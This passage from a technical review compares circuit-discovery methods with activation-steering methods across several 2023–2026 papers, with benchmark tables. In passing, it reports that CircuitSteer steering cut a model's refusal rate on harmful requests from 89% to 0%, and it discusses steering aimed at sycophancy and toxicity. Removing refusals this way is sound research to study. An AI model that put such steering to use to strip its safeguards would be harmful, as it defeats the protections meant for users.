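Circuit Fingerprints is worse than EAP-IG in all 11 comparisons. It is better than plain EAP in one, tied in three and worse in seven. The average scores, where lower is better, are 0.030 for EAP-IG, 0.046 for EAP and 0.061 for Circuit Fingerprints. Saurez and colleagues, who did not set out to beat the gradient methods, describe the performance as comparable and attribute part of the gap to simplifications in their method.

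If circuits recover none of the model's performance below some size and all of it above that size, CMD is roughly that size as a fraction of all connections. Under this assumption, the fingerprint circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small needs about 1,900 of the 32,491 connections, compared with about 1,000 for the EAP-IG circuit. Both scores are still far better than the 0.75 of random circuits.

Mueller and colleagues tested information flow routes, an earlier method without gradients or patching, which keeps a connection when one component's output is similar to the next component's input. Its CMD was 0.42 for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.69 for IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.60 for multiple choice in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Circuit Fingerprints did much better, with 0.06, 0.04 and 0.09 in the same settings. Similarity between activations is evidently not enough. The improvement could come from the answer-token direction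 or from contrasting prompts, which the earlier method does not use.

The CPR scores contain errors. Most are fractions, but four multiple-choice entries are 92.0, 94.0, 95.0 and 95.0, presumably percentages. One entry pairs a CMD of 0.00 with a CPR of 1.50, which is impossible because CPR can exceed 1 only if faithfulness exceeds 1 at some circuit sizes, and CMD counts all of that excess. A CPR of 1.50 therefore requires a CMD of at least 0.50. The baselines also differ from those on the original benchmark. For IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Saurez and colleagues list 0.05 for EAP, while Mueller and colleagues got 0.15. This is the only comparison where Circuit Fingerprints beats EAP.

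Saurez and colleagues suggest that their method improves with model size because larger models keep concepts more separate. On IOI, its CMD falls from 0.06 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the largest, but EAP-IG's also falls, from 0.03 to 0.00. There is no steady trend on multiple choice. The four models come from four different families and none exceeds 1.3 billion parameters, so I wouldn't expect the trend to be informative about much larger models.

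### How much is new

Measuring what a component writes along an output direction is an established technique called direct logit attribution. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) applies it to subject-verb agreement, and Wang and colleagues did much the same for name movers. If o is a component's output in the stream on the clean prompt, o′ its output on the corrupted one, and u an unembedding vector, the two scores are

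direct logit attribution = o · (u(Mary) − u(Bob))

fingerprint score = (o − o′) · (r(Mary) − r(Bob)) / ‖r(Mary) − r(Bob)‖

The fingerprint score compares two prompts, which can prevent a known error. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six third-layer heads mostly erase the output of a first-layer head. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution indicated that the first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top". This apparent contribution stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it didn't depend on the prompt. Taking the difference between two prompts would remove a constant contribution like this one, but not an erased signal that varies with the prompt. The head that writes such a signal and the heads that erase it could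 all get large scores, with opposite signs.

The other change is the direction, and it is less clear why this should work. The model uses the last-layer stream at "Mary" to predict the word *after* "Mary", so there is no general reason for this vector to point towards "Mary" as an output.

The good results may have a simpler explanation, however. All four test models use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. When a token is run alone, its stream starts as its embedding and every layer adds to it, so r(Mary) − r(Bob) includes the term u(Mary) − u(Bob). The method may work to the extent that this term remains at the last layer. If so, it is direct logit attribution with a noisier direction. One could check this by substituting the unembedding difference and rerunning the benchmark, or by testing models with separate embeddings, as many larger models have. Saurez and colleagues report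 neither test. The backward pass is the more distinctive part of their method, since direct logit attribution misses components that affect the logits only through other components.

Both scores leave out layer normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small. For each head, they compared direct logit attribution with the change in the logits when they removed the head's output and recomputed the final normalisation. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero.

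An error in size needn't change the ranking of components, though. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares projections onto the vocabulary with direct effects measured by patching, and the two differed only in magnitude for the neurons examined. Wang and colleagues also got similar correlations for name movers when they tried to account for the normalisation. So omitting the normalisation is probably not the main reason why Circuit Fingerprints trails EAP-IG.

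### Work at earlier positions

The restriction to the final token may matter more. In IOI, the previous token heads act just after the first "Bob". The duplicate token heads act at the second "Bob", as do the induction heads, which help detect the repetition by finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. These three types make up 9 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A score that uses only the final position can be used to identify the S-inhibition heads, which act there, but not to trace the signal back to these earlier heads.

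Saurez and colleagues' results for individual heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. In their main example, the fingerprint scores and EAP-IG both pick out heads in layers 9 to 11, where the name movers are. They also found that the query accounts for most of a name mover's score, as expected if S-inhibition heads act on the queries.

But duplicate token heads and previous token heads also had negative total contributions, alongside the negative name movers. Saurez and colleagues interpret the negative heads as suppressing incorrect completions. In patching experiments reported in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) corrupted each of the five duplicate token and previous token heads in turn, and each time the preference for the right name fell, by between 0.06 and 0.54 logits. These heads therefore help the model answer correctly, and their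 negative scores probably reflect what they write at "to", where they don't perform their main function.

### Patching as a standard

A disagreement with patching isn't always a mistake, because patching doesn't give a single answer either. As with the name movers and their backups, the drop in the logit difference from corrupting a component can differ from the rise from restoring it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two results an interaction effect:

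interaction = drop from corrupting − rise from restoring

For one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, restoring raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting lowered it by only 0.29. The interaction was −2.28 because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss on the clean prompt. The head ranks first of 144 by restoring and twelfth by corrupting. An induction head in layer 5 showed the reverse pattern: corrupting it lowered the logit difference by 1.08, but restoring it raised the difference by only 0.02. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so the restored signal had no repeated name to act on.

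Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals

δ_MᵀHδ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything else that reaches the stream at that point, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the model's output. If the later layers were linear, H would be zero and the two tests would agree. The direct fingerprint score is linear in the component's output, so it has no interaction term and can't match both tests when they differ this much. The Shapley step does handle interactions within a head, by splitting them equally. In the example above, the query and value together gained 0.4 more than they did separately, and each received half.

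The size of the problem depends on the task and the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two tests for IOI was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names and 0.92 when it only swapped the two names. For subject-verb agreement, the correlation was 0.996 because the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI was as low as 0.15.

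This makes subject-verb agreement the fairest of the three tasks for judging a new method against patching, assuming Saurez and colleagues used the usual kind of prompts. Circuit Fingerprints did worst on this task relative to the alternatives, scoring below both EAP and EAP-IG on all four models, so ambiguity in the standard is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Interactions also affect faithfulness scores, which involve patching many components at once. In the IOI experiments, corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also corrupted, a change that no list of individual scores can capture. Mueller and colleagues saw a related problem when they patched every connection exactly, one at a time. For IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for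 EAP-IG, although they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slower.

Patching can also put a model into states it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such states can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. Searching for a circuit only by measuring activations avoids this risk, but Saurez and colleagues still use patching to score the circuits they find.

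### Are circuits stable across prompts?

Circuit Fingerprints needs contrasting prompts, so its results should depend on the choice of contrast, as patching results do. Other recent methods avoid this, including *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which needs gradients but no corrupted prompts. It averages a model's gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt and ranks components by their contribution to the dominant directions. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it did about as well as the EAP family or better.

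In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and work backwards, looking for the signals that make each head attend where it does. They use neither patching nor corrupted prompts. Because they can trace each prompt separately, they can test the premise that circuits are stable. In GPT-2, the circuits for IOI depended strongly on which of the two names came first, and in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. When the same task appeared in four languages, the models reused many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

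Some variation between circuits comes from the search itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked different, but connections that seemed specific to rare or common words also worked for words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two methods can therefore select different connections and both be right, so differences between the circuits found by Circuit Fingerprints and EAP-IG don't necessarily mean that Circuit Fingerprints is wrong.

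Franco and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as noise, because the signals differed systematically with the form of the prompt. They suggest that components are more stable across prompts than the directions through which they communicate. The difference between a lone "Mary" and a lone "Bob" is the same for every prompt. It may be good at finding the heads that write the name at the end, because they do so in any phrasing. But GPT-2's earlier signals depend on the order of the names, and the difference contains no information about that order.

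## Steering at the components a circuit analysis selects

Saurez and colleagues also claim that the directions used to identify a circuit can change what the model writes. They tested this on IOI by steering the attention heads their discovery algorithm selected, which pushed the model from "Mary" towards "Bob". A good result in such a test could be explained by either the choice of vector or the choice of heads.

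### The IOI steering test

The method works in each head's own output space. It starts with the representations of several answer tokens, some related to the source (the answer to remove) and some to the target (the answer to insert). It subtracts their mean μ and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If u₁, …, uₘ are these directions and r_s is the prototype of the source, presumably the average of its tokens, then the source direction is

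d_s = Σᵢ ((r_s − μ) · uᵢ) uᵢ

The target direction d_t has the same form. Let d̂_s and d̂_t be the two directions scaled to length 1, and X the head's activation. If the target is a known token, as in IOI, the steered activation is

X′ = X − ‖d_s − d_t‖ d̂_s + ‖d_s − d_t‖ d̂_t

For styles such as emotions, which have no single target token, the size of the push comes from the source alone:

X′ = X − ‖d_s‖ (d̂_s − d̂_t)

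The first step of both rules subtracts a fixed amount of the source direction, no matter how much of it X contains, so it doesn't necessarily remove the source. Both rules are therefore ordinary steering with a constant vector at each head.

With one token per answer, the vector is simple. Suppose a head represents "Mary" as (3, 1) and "Bob" as (1, 3). The mean is (2, 2), so d_s = (1, −1) and d_t = (−1, 1). The second rule adds (−2, 2), which is "Bob" minus "Mary", and the first adds twice as much, (−4, 4). The SVD changes nothing here. With more tokens, it matters only if one discards some directions, and Saurez and colleagues don't say how many they keep.

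Across 100 IOI prompts, steering at full strength reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.014. Activation patching with corrupted inputs, used as an upper bound, reduced it to 0.0. The logit difference between the correct and the wrong name fell to −4.07 with steering and −7.34 with patching.

The logit difference is the more informative result, because almost any large disturbance can make a correct answer improbable. A difference of −4.07 means "Bob" was about 59 times as likely as "Mary", so the heads' output evidently pushed the model towards "Bob" and didn't just break the circuit. Saurez and colleagues write that subject-verb agreement and multiple choice gave similar results, but the appendix that should contain both sets of curves has plots only for IOI and multiple choice.

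### Are these the same directions?

Discovery uses a single vector for the whole model, the last-layer difference Δr between the lone answer tokens. It maps this vector back into each head's space as WᵀΔr. Steering uses a separate subspace at each head. Whether the discovery vector and the steering subspace agree at a head depends on how a token's "representation" in that head is defined, which Saurez and colleagues leave unclear.

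If the steering vector is built from the last-layer stream carried back through Wᵀ, then with two tokens it is parallel to the discovery direction. If it is built from the head's own output on the lone token, the two generally differ. In that case the discovery direction is much like a filter, measuring how much a change in the head's output counts towards the answer, while the steering vector is much like a pattern, showing how the output changes when the head reads a different name.

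Under the second reading, the result also has a less interesting explanation. Name movers copy the names they attend to. When the input is "Bob" alone, a name mover can attend only to "Bob", so its output is roughly what it would copy from "Bob" in a sentence. Adding that output at the end of an IOI prompt and subtracting the one for "Mary" should have about the same effect as redirecting the head's attention. This would work even if lone tokens contained no information about the rest of the circuit.

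A few controls would settle most of this:

- adding random vectors of the same length at the same heads, to test the direction
- adding the answer-token vectors at the same number of random heads, to test the selection
- steering with WᵀΔr itself, and reporting its cosine with the vector actually used, to test whether discovery and steering share a direction

Saurez and colleagues report none of these controls. The second matters most, because a vector that contains "Bob" minus "Mary" might make "Bob" more likely when added at any of many places in the model. *Representations in Motion* (2026) includes a control of this kind for patching. Patching a few top-ranked heads recovered most of the effect on the model's answer, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Ideally, IOI steering would show the same difference.

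### Heads that produce a response and heads that reveal it

Even with an ordinary steering vector, circuit analysis could help by showing where to add it. The usual alternative is to choose places where a probe can detect the relevant information. Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention (ITI), for example, trains a linear probe on every attention head and steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. But a probe can be accurate even when later layers never use the information it detects.

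*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by causal effect instead. Most circuit analysis needs a one-token answer, but no single token makes a response a poem. The paper's method, GCM, also addresses this limitation.

GCM starts with pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and saves the model's full response to each. It then runs the model on the prose prompt, replaces one head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and computes

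indirect effect = log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

Both probabilities are for the prose prompt with the head patched. The formula omits the corresponding difference without patching, which is the same for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking. The responses already exist, so scoring a head doesn't require generating or judging new text. The top few percent of heads then receive a steering vector.

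Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried two rankings that take less compute. One replaces patching with attribution patching. The other, knockout, sets each head's output to zero, so it doesn't use the contrasting prompt. They compared the heads chosen by all three rankings with probe-selected and random heads on inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and turning prose into verse. The models were SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. A response counted as a success only if a Llama-3.1-70B judge gave it the top score for the target concept, relevance and fluency.

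In the February 2026 version, success averaged 0.40 for both patching and attribution patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts. Probes therefore improved on random selection by about half as much as patching did. The poor result for knockouts is understandable, since zeroing a head shows what the model loses without it, not what the head could do with a different input. *CausalDetox*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, addresses this by selecting heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxicity.

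The averages hide large differences. For refusal in Qwen, the success rates were 0.46 with causally selected heads and 0.20 with probe-selected ones. Probes won in some of the verse and OLMo settings. The results for SOLAR show how much depends on the steering method:

| Task in SOLAR | Steering method | Patching | Attribution patching | Knockout | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
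| Refusal | Mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | Mean | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Verse | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse | Mean | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Difference-of-means steering adds a vector to each head's output, while mean steering overwrites the output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts. The best heads to steer depend on the method. For verse, heads selected by patching work better for adding, and heads selected by probes work better for overwriting. Overwriting may do more damage at heads with a large causal effect because it also deletes everything else they carry.

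There were 18 comparisons for each steering method. At least one of the three GCM variants significantly beat the baseline in 94% of them with difference of means, 78% with mean steering, and 44% with a learned intervention. This test is lenient because only one of the three variants has to beat the baseline. The lower figure for the learned intervention suggests that training can compensate for a poor choice of heads.

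Each score is an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, so rankings that work across many settings score higher, and the average doesn't show each ranking's best result. With GCM, steering at most 5% of the heads reached at least 80% success on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR. For sycophancy, however, steering a random 3% of heads reached 100%. Steering every head also worked equally well for some models and tasks. On prompts from other datasets, success was 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, but only 10–30% for sycophancy.

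Causal selection often makes a small intervention work, but the intervention doesn't always need to be small. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect selection to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they didn't test such goals.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the next word

Patching isn't the only alternative to probes. One can also choose heads by direct logit attribution, the closest relative of the fingerprint score.

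In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the unembedding vector only to select which attention heads to steer when a user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt, the operator's instruction that should take priority. For each head, they compare how much the two instructions contribute to the logit of the model's predicted first token. Where the user's instruction contributes more, they scale up the head's value vectors for the system prompt and scale down those for the user's text. This rescales vectors the model has already computed and does not add a new direction. In the simplest setting, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 83.5% of the time, up from 6.8%. Steering the selected heads also worked better than steering random heads or the heads that the rule left out.

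In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) score the steering vector itself. They prompt a model to answer maths questions directly, and sort the questions by whether the answer was right. At each head, θ is the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ. Steering adds ασθ to the head's output, where α sets the strength.

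To choose the heads, they compare the first tokens of right and wrong answers. If Δp is the difference between the two frequency distributions and W_U is the matrix of unembedding vectors, the target direction in the stream is u = W_UᵀΔp. A head's score is

s = u · (W_O σθ)

This score estimates what the steering push would write, whereas the fingerprint score measures what a head writes when the prompt changes. COMPASS restricts the search to a few adjacent layers and steers the eight heads with the highest scores. Each cell below lists percent accuracy without steering, with ITI, and with COMPASS, in that order.

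| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | SVAMP (one-step arithmetic) | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 / 73.8 / 83.7 | 81.0 / 68.7 / 85.7 | 42.4 / 23.6 / 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 / 71.9 / 89.8 | 81.0 / 44.3 / 90.7 | 55.2 / 30.6 / 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 / 22.3 / 88.0 | 74.7 / 64.0 / 79.3 | 68.4 / 30.3 / 79.8 |

COMPASS helped in all nine cases, while ITI helped in one and often did serious harm. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the heads whose activations best predict correctness are often the wrong ones to steer. But their ITI baseline also steers along a different vector, taken from the probe, so the gap may not come only from the choice of heads.

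The COMPASS ablations test the choice of heads and the choice of vectors separately, with controls that the IOI test lacks. On MATH-500, Llama scored 40.8% without steering in this experiment and 45.0% with COMPASS. Steering eight random heads from the same layers with the same kind of correctness vector gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads with random vectors gave 39.7%. Both choices seem to matter, but the gap between selected and random heads is only about 20 of 500 questions. Llama's gain on GSM8K was much larger, so comparing selected and random heads there would have been a stronger test.

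On GSM8K, Dutta and colleagues varied the number of heads they steered. Accuracy was 65.0% without steering, 75.1% with one head, 80.4% with two, 81.9% with four and 83.7% with eight. Reversing the vector's sign lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

It's less clear that COMPASS steers correctness. Right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The steered models wrote out short derivations, which the original prompt had discouraged. Steering worked best at the last layer in Llama and the last two in Qwen, where a push affects the logits almost directly. The pushes were also very large, about 16 and 26 standard deviations in the experiment that compared layers. COMPASS may mainly change how the answer begins, after which the model solves the problem as it normally would. One could test this by starting the unsteered model's answer with "To", but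 the ablations vary only the layers, heads and vector.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, where it always writes out its search, including dead ends and backtracking. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end. But none of the steering vectors tested reliably improved the answers, even those optimised to do so. Steering at heads chosen for how well they separated right from wrong answers was not consistently better than steering at random heads. These results agree with COMPASS's finding that being able to decode a property from a component is a poor guide to whether steering there will work. They also suggest that a correctness vector may not help much when a model already writes out its work, though a model this small is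 weak evidence about large ones.

### Using the same words to choose heads and vectors

*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) presents LocUS, a method that comes closer to using one set of directions for both circuit discovery and steering. LocUS takes a list of words associated with a property, such as toxicity, and uses their unembedding vectors twice.

To select heads, LocUS first runs an algorithm that looks, for each head, for up to 50 of these word vectors whose weighted sums best reconstruct the head's outputs over a set of examples. A head's score is the fraction of its outputs' squared length that the reconstruction explains, and LocUS keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average. It then maps the word vectors back into each selected head's space, picks 20 of them, and restricts the usual difference-of-means vector to their span.

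The selection uses no patching or gradients. According to Tallini and colleagues, ITI's probes rank heads by how well they detect a property, while LocUS ranks them by how strongly they write it. In their experiments, a probe could detect the property from many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly in its vocabulary.

However, the selection is fairly crude. For positive and negative film reviews, the highest-scoring head in deepseek-7b wrote words such as "film", "movie" and "story", which have little to do with sentiment. The second-highest-scoring head wrote words including "terrible", "great" and "wonderful". The word vectors explained only about 11% of the first head's output and about 9% of the second's.

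The experiments measured the toxicity rate, the rate of positive film reviews and a sycophancy score from 0 to 100. Steering should lower all three. "Heads only" means that LocUS selects the heads but doesn't restrict the vector.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Every layer | ITI | LocUS, heads only | Full LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
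| Toxicity, deepseek-7b | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Toxicity, Llama-8B | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Sentiment, Mistral-7B | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.444 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Sentiment, deepseek-7b | 0.658 | 0.365 | 0.202 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Sentiment, Llama-8B | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.185 | 0.070 | 0.119 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, deepseek-7b | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
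| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 83.8 |

Full LocUS beats both steering at every layer and ITI in eight of the nine cases. Most of the gain comes from the choice of heads. Restricting the vector as well does better than heads-only steering in five cases and worse in four, of which Tallini and colleagues mention only one, sentiment in Llama. Restricting the vector at every head does worse than full LocUS in eight cases. The shared directions are therefore more useful for finding heads than for shaping the vector added at them. They may still reduce side effects a little, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were slightly higher with the restriction in six of the nine cases.

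The advantage over ITI is harder to interpret because some of it may come from pushing harder. LocUS takes the total push of a vector applied at every layer and concentrates it on 3–5% of the heads, whereas ITI used its originally published strengths. The difference shows in perplexity on Wikipedia text, which for sentiment in deepseek rose from 8.3 to 13.8 with LocUS but only to 8.5 with ITI. Strength can't explain all of the advantage, because ITI increased toxicity in two models, and a stronger push in the same direction would probably not have helped.

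LocUS also needs the property to have a characteristic vocabulary. Toxicity and sentiment have obvious ones, but it's less clear what words a sycophantic answer would contain, and no method achieved more than a trivial reduction in sycophancy in Llama.

### Circuits of sparse autoencoder features

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds a circuit from sparse autoencoder features at four or five layers, rather than from attention heads. It connects a feature at one layer to a feature at the next if both are active on the same text and their decoder directions, which the autoencoder uses for reconstruction, have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It keeps the 30 connections that most distinguish examples of a behaviour from contrasting examples. The steering vector at each layer is the average decoder direction of the circuit's features at that layer.

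The method measures a feature's activity with the encoder but steers along its decoder direction, so success would show that the same *features* serve detection and steering, but not that the same directions do. "Circuit" is also a strong word for what the method selects, since a cosine of 0.10 is an angle of 84°, which is nearly perpendicular, and two features can be active together without one causing the other. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria only approximate causal influence and rely on the ablations to support the causal claim.

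The tests covered two toxicity datasets, anger and sycophancy, each in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A result counted only if steering reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and perplexity stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original value. CircuitSteer was the only method with a valid result in all eight cases. It achieved the largest reduction in three cases, while ITI achieved the largest in four but had no valid result in three others. For sycophancy in Llama, ITI reduced the behaviour by 0.356 and CircuitSteer by 0.156. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found that probe-derived vectors at attention heads were the most effective of the strategies it compared. For some behaviours, detection can evidently be a good guide to steering.

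The ablations are less favourable to CircuitSteer than Saadatinia and colleagues suggest. They conclude that trained features, aligned directions and multiple layers are all necessary. The table gives the reduction in the behaviour, followed by perplexity relative to the unsteered model. A dash means perplexity fell outside the allowed range.

| Version | Sycophancy, Gemma | Sycophancy, Llama | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Llama |
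|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 / 1.04 | 0.128 / 1.49 | 0.075 / 1.06 | 0.090 / 0.12 |
| No alignment rule | – | 0.093 / 1.34 | 0.088 / 0.97 | 0.073 / 0.11 |
| Random features | – | – | 0.062 / 1.01 | – |
| One layer | – | 0.193 / 1.04 | 0.057 / 0.94 | 0.090 / 0.12 |

Only sycophancy in Gemma clearly needs all three ingredients. In Llama, steering one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did and changed perplexity much less. For toxicity in Gemma, dropping the alignment rule improved the result, and random features achieved over 80% of the full method's reduction. Llama's perplexity of 0.12 times the original is suspicious, because very low perplexity often means repetitive text.

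The evidence that the features add something beyond the choice of layers is better. When Saadatinia and colleagues added difference-of-means vectors at the same layers, perplexity soon became too high, and they got no valid result for sycophancy. On a separate set of harmful requests, CircuitSteer lowered Llama's refusal rate from 89% to 0%, while a single-layer difference of means at the same strength had almost no effect. These comparisons favour the whole method over simpler steering, but they don't show that its advantage comes from the connections between features.

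### The cost of an effective location

Steering a head that strongly influences the output may also harm the model's other abilities. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) ranks heads by the risk that steering them will divert attention from important parts of the text. Steering the riskiest heads changed the target behaviour more than steering the heads that best detected it, but it also damaged performance on other tasks more. LocUS's increases in perplexity could reflect a similar trade-off. Probe-selected heads may sometimes look safe only because steering them does little, so a fair comparison of selection rules would match them on side effects as well as on the number of heads and the steering strength.

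## Direct comparisons of detection directions and steering directions

Researchers first compared detection and steering directions in 2023, in work on truthfulness. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B with either the weights of a linear probe or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. The difference of means worked clearly better. A second probe, constrained to be perpendicular to the first, also detected truth better than chance, so more than one direction could be used for detection.

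Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the difference of means classified statements about as accurately as other probes, but intervening along it had more effect on the model's answers. They explain this with an example in which truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature lies along (1, 1). Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, tilts its direction towards (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) as long as the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false statements.

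*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports the same ranking for a different intervention, which reflects an activation across the plane perpendicular to the probe's direction. However, the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the difference of means was the most robust detector.

These experiments compared only a few fixed directions, so a direction between them might have done better at detection or steering. A direction could also have performed best just because it disturbed the model more.

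### From the best detector to the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker address both problems. They test a whole family of directions, each scaled to length 1:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ the within-class covariance and I the identity matrix. When λ is small, the covariance strongly affects the direction, making it the kind of detector that theory recommends. As λ grows, the direction turns towards Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

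In the earlier two-dimensional example, with Δμ = (1, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25, τ is 2.125. Setting λ = τ gives the direction (0.36, 0.93), which has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for the ideal detector and 0.75 for the difference of means. In a real model, the ideal detector cannot be computed because there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. A positive λ is therefore necessary, and a moderate value gives the best detector.

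The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, each prompt was the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible".

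To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each push until it had the same side effect on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p₁:

side effect = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is 0 if steering changes nothing. The allowed side effect was small, between 0.001 and 0.003. At that level, steering with the difference of means roughly doubled the odds of positive words over negative ones. The results therefore concern gentle steering, although the pattern was similar when the allowed side effect was a quarter as large or four times as large.

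For both detection and steering, the table gives the range of λ values that could not be distinguished from the best value using the data. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of Δμ.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ, detection | Best λ, steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
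| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means (Δμ) than the best detection direction was. For truthfulness, the best detection direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ (99–111%), and directions between the two steered 27–56% better than Δμ. Δμ was a much worse detector than the best detection direction, with AUROCs of 0.60–0.89. In Gemma, it detected truthfulness (0.60) and sentiment (0.63) barely better than chance, but it still steered both.

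Sadeghi and Becker also tested the assumption that only movement along Δμ affects behaviour. If so, one can predict a direction's effect from its cosine with Δμ and how far one can push along it before reaching the side-effect limit. Near the detector end, the cosine was only 0.25–0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3–1.5 times as long, too little to make up for the poor alignment. The prediction identified the best steering range in all six cases. For truthfulness in Qwen at λ = 10τ, the predicted effect was 0.79 times that of Δμ, and the measured effect was 0.80 times. But the predictions were too low throughout for Gemma and for the in-between sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen, so movement perpendicular to Δμ must sometimes steer too.

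### Matched texts and other layers

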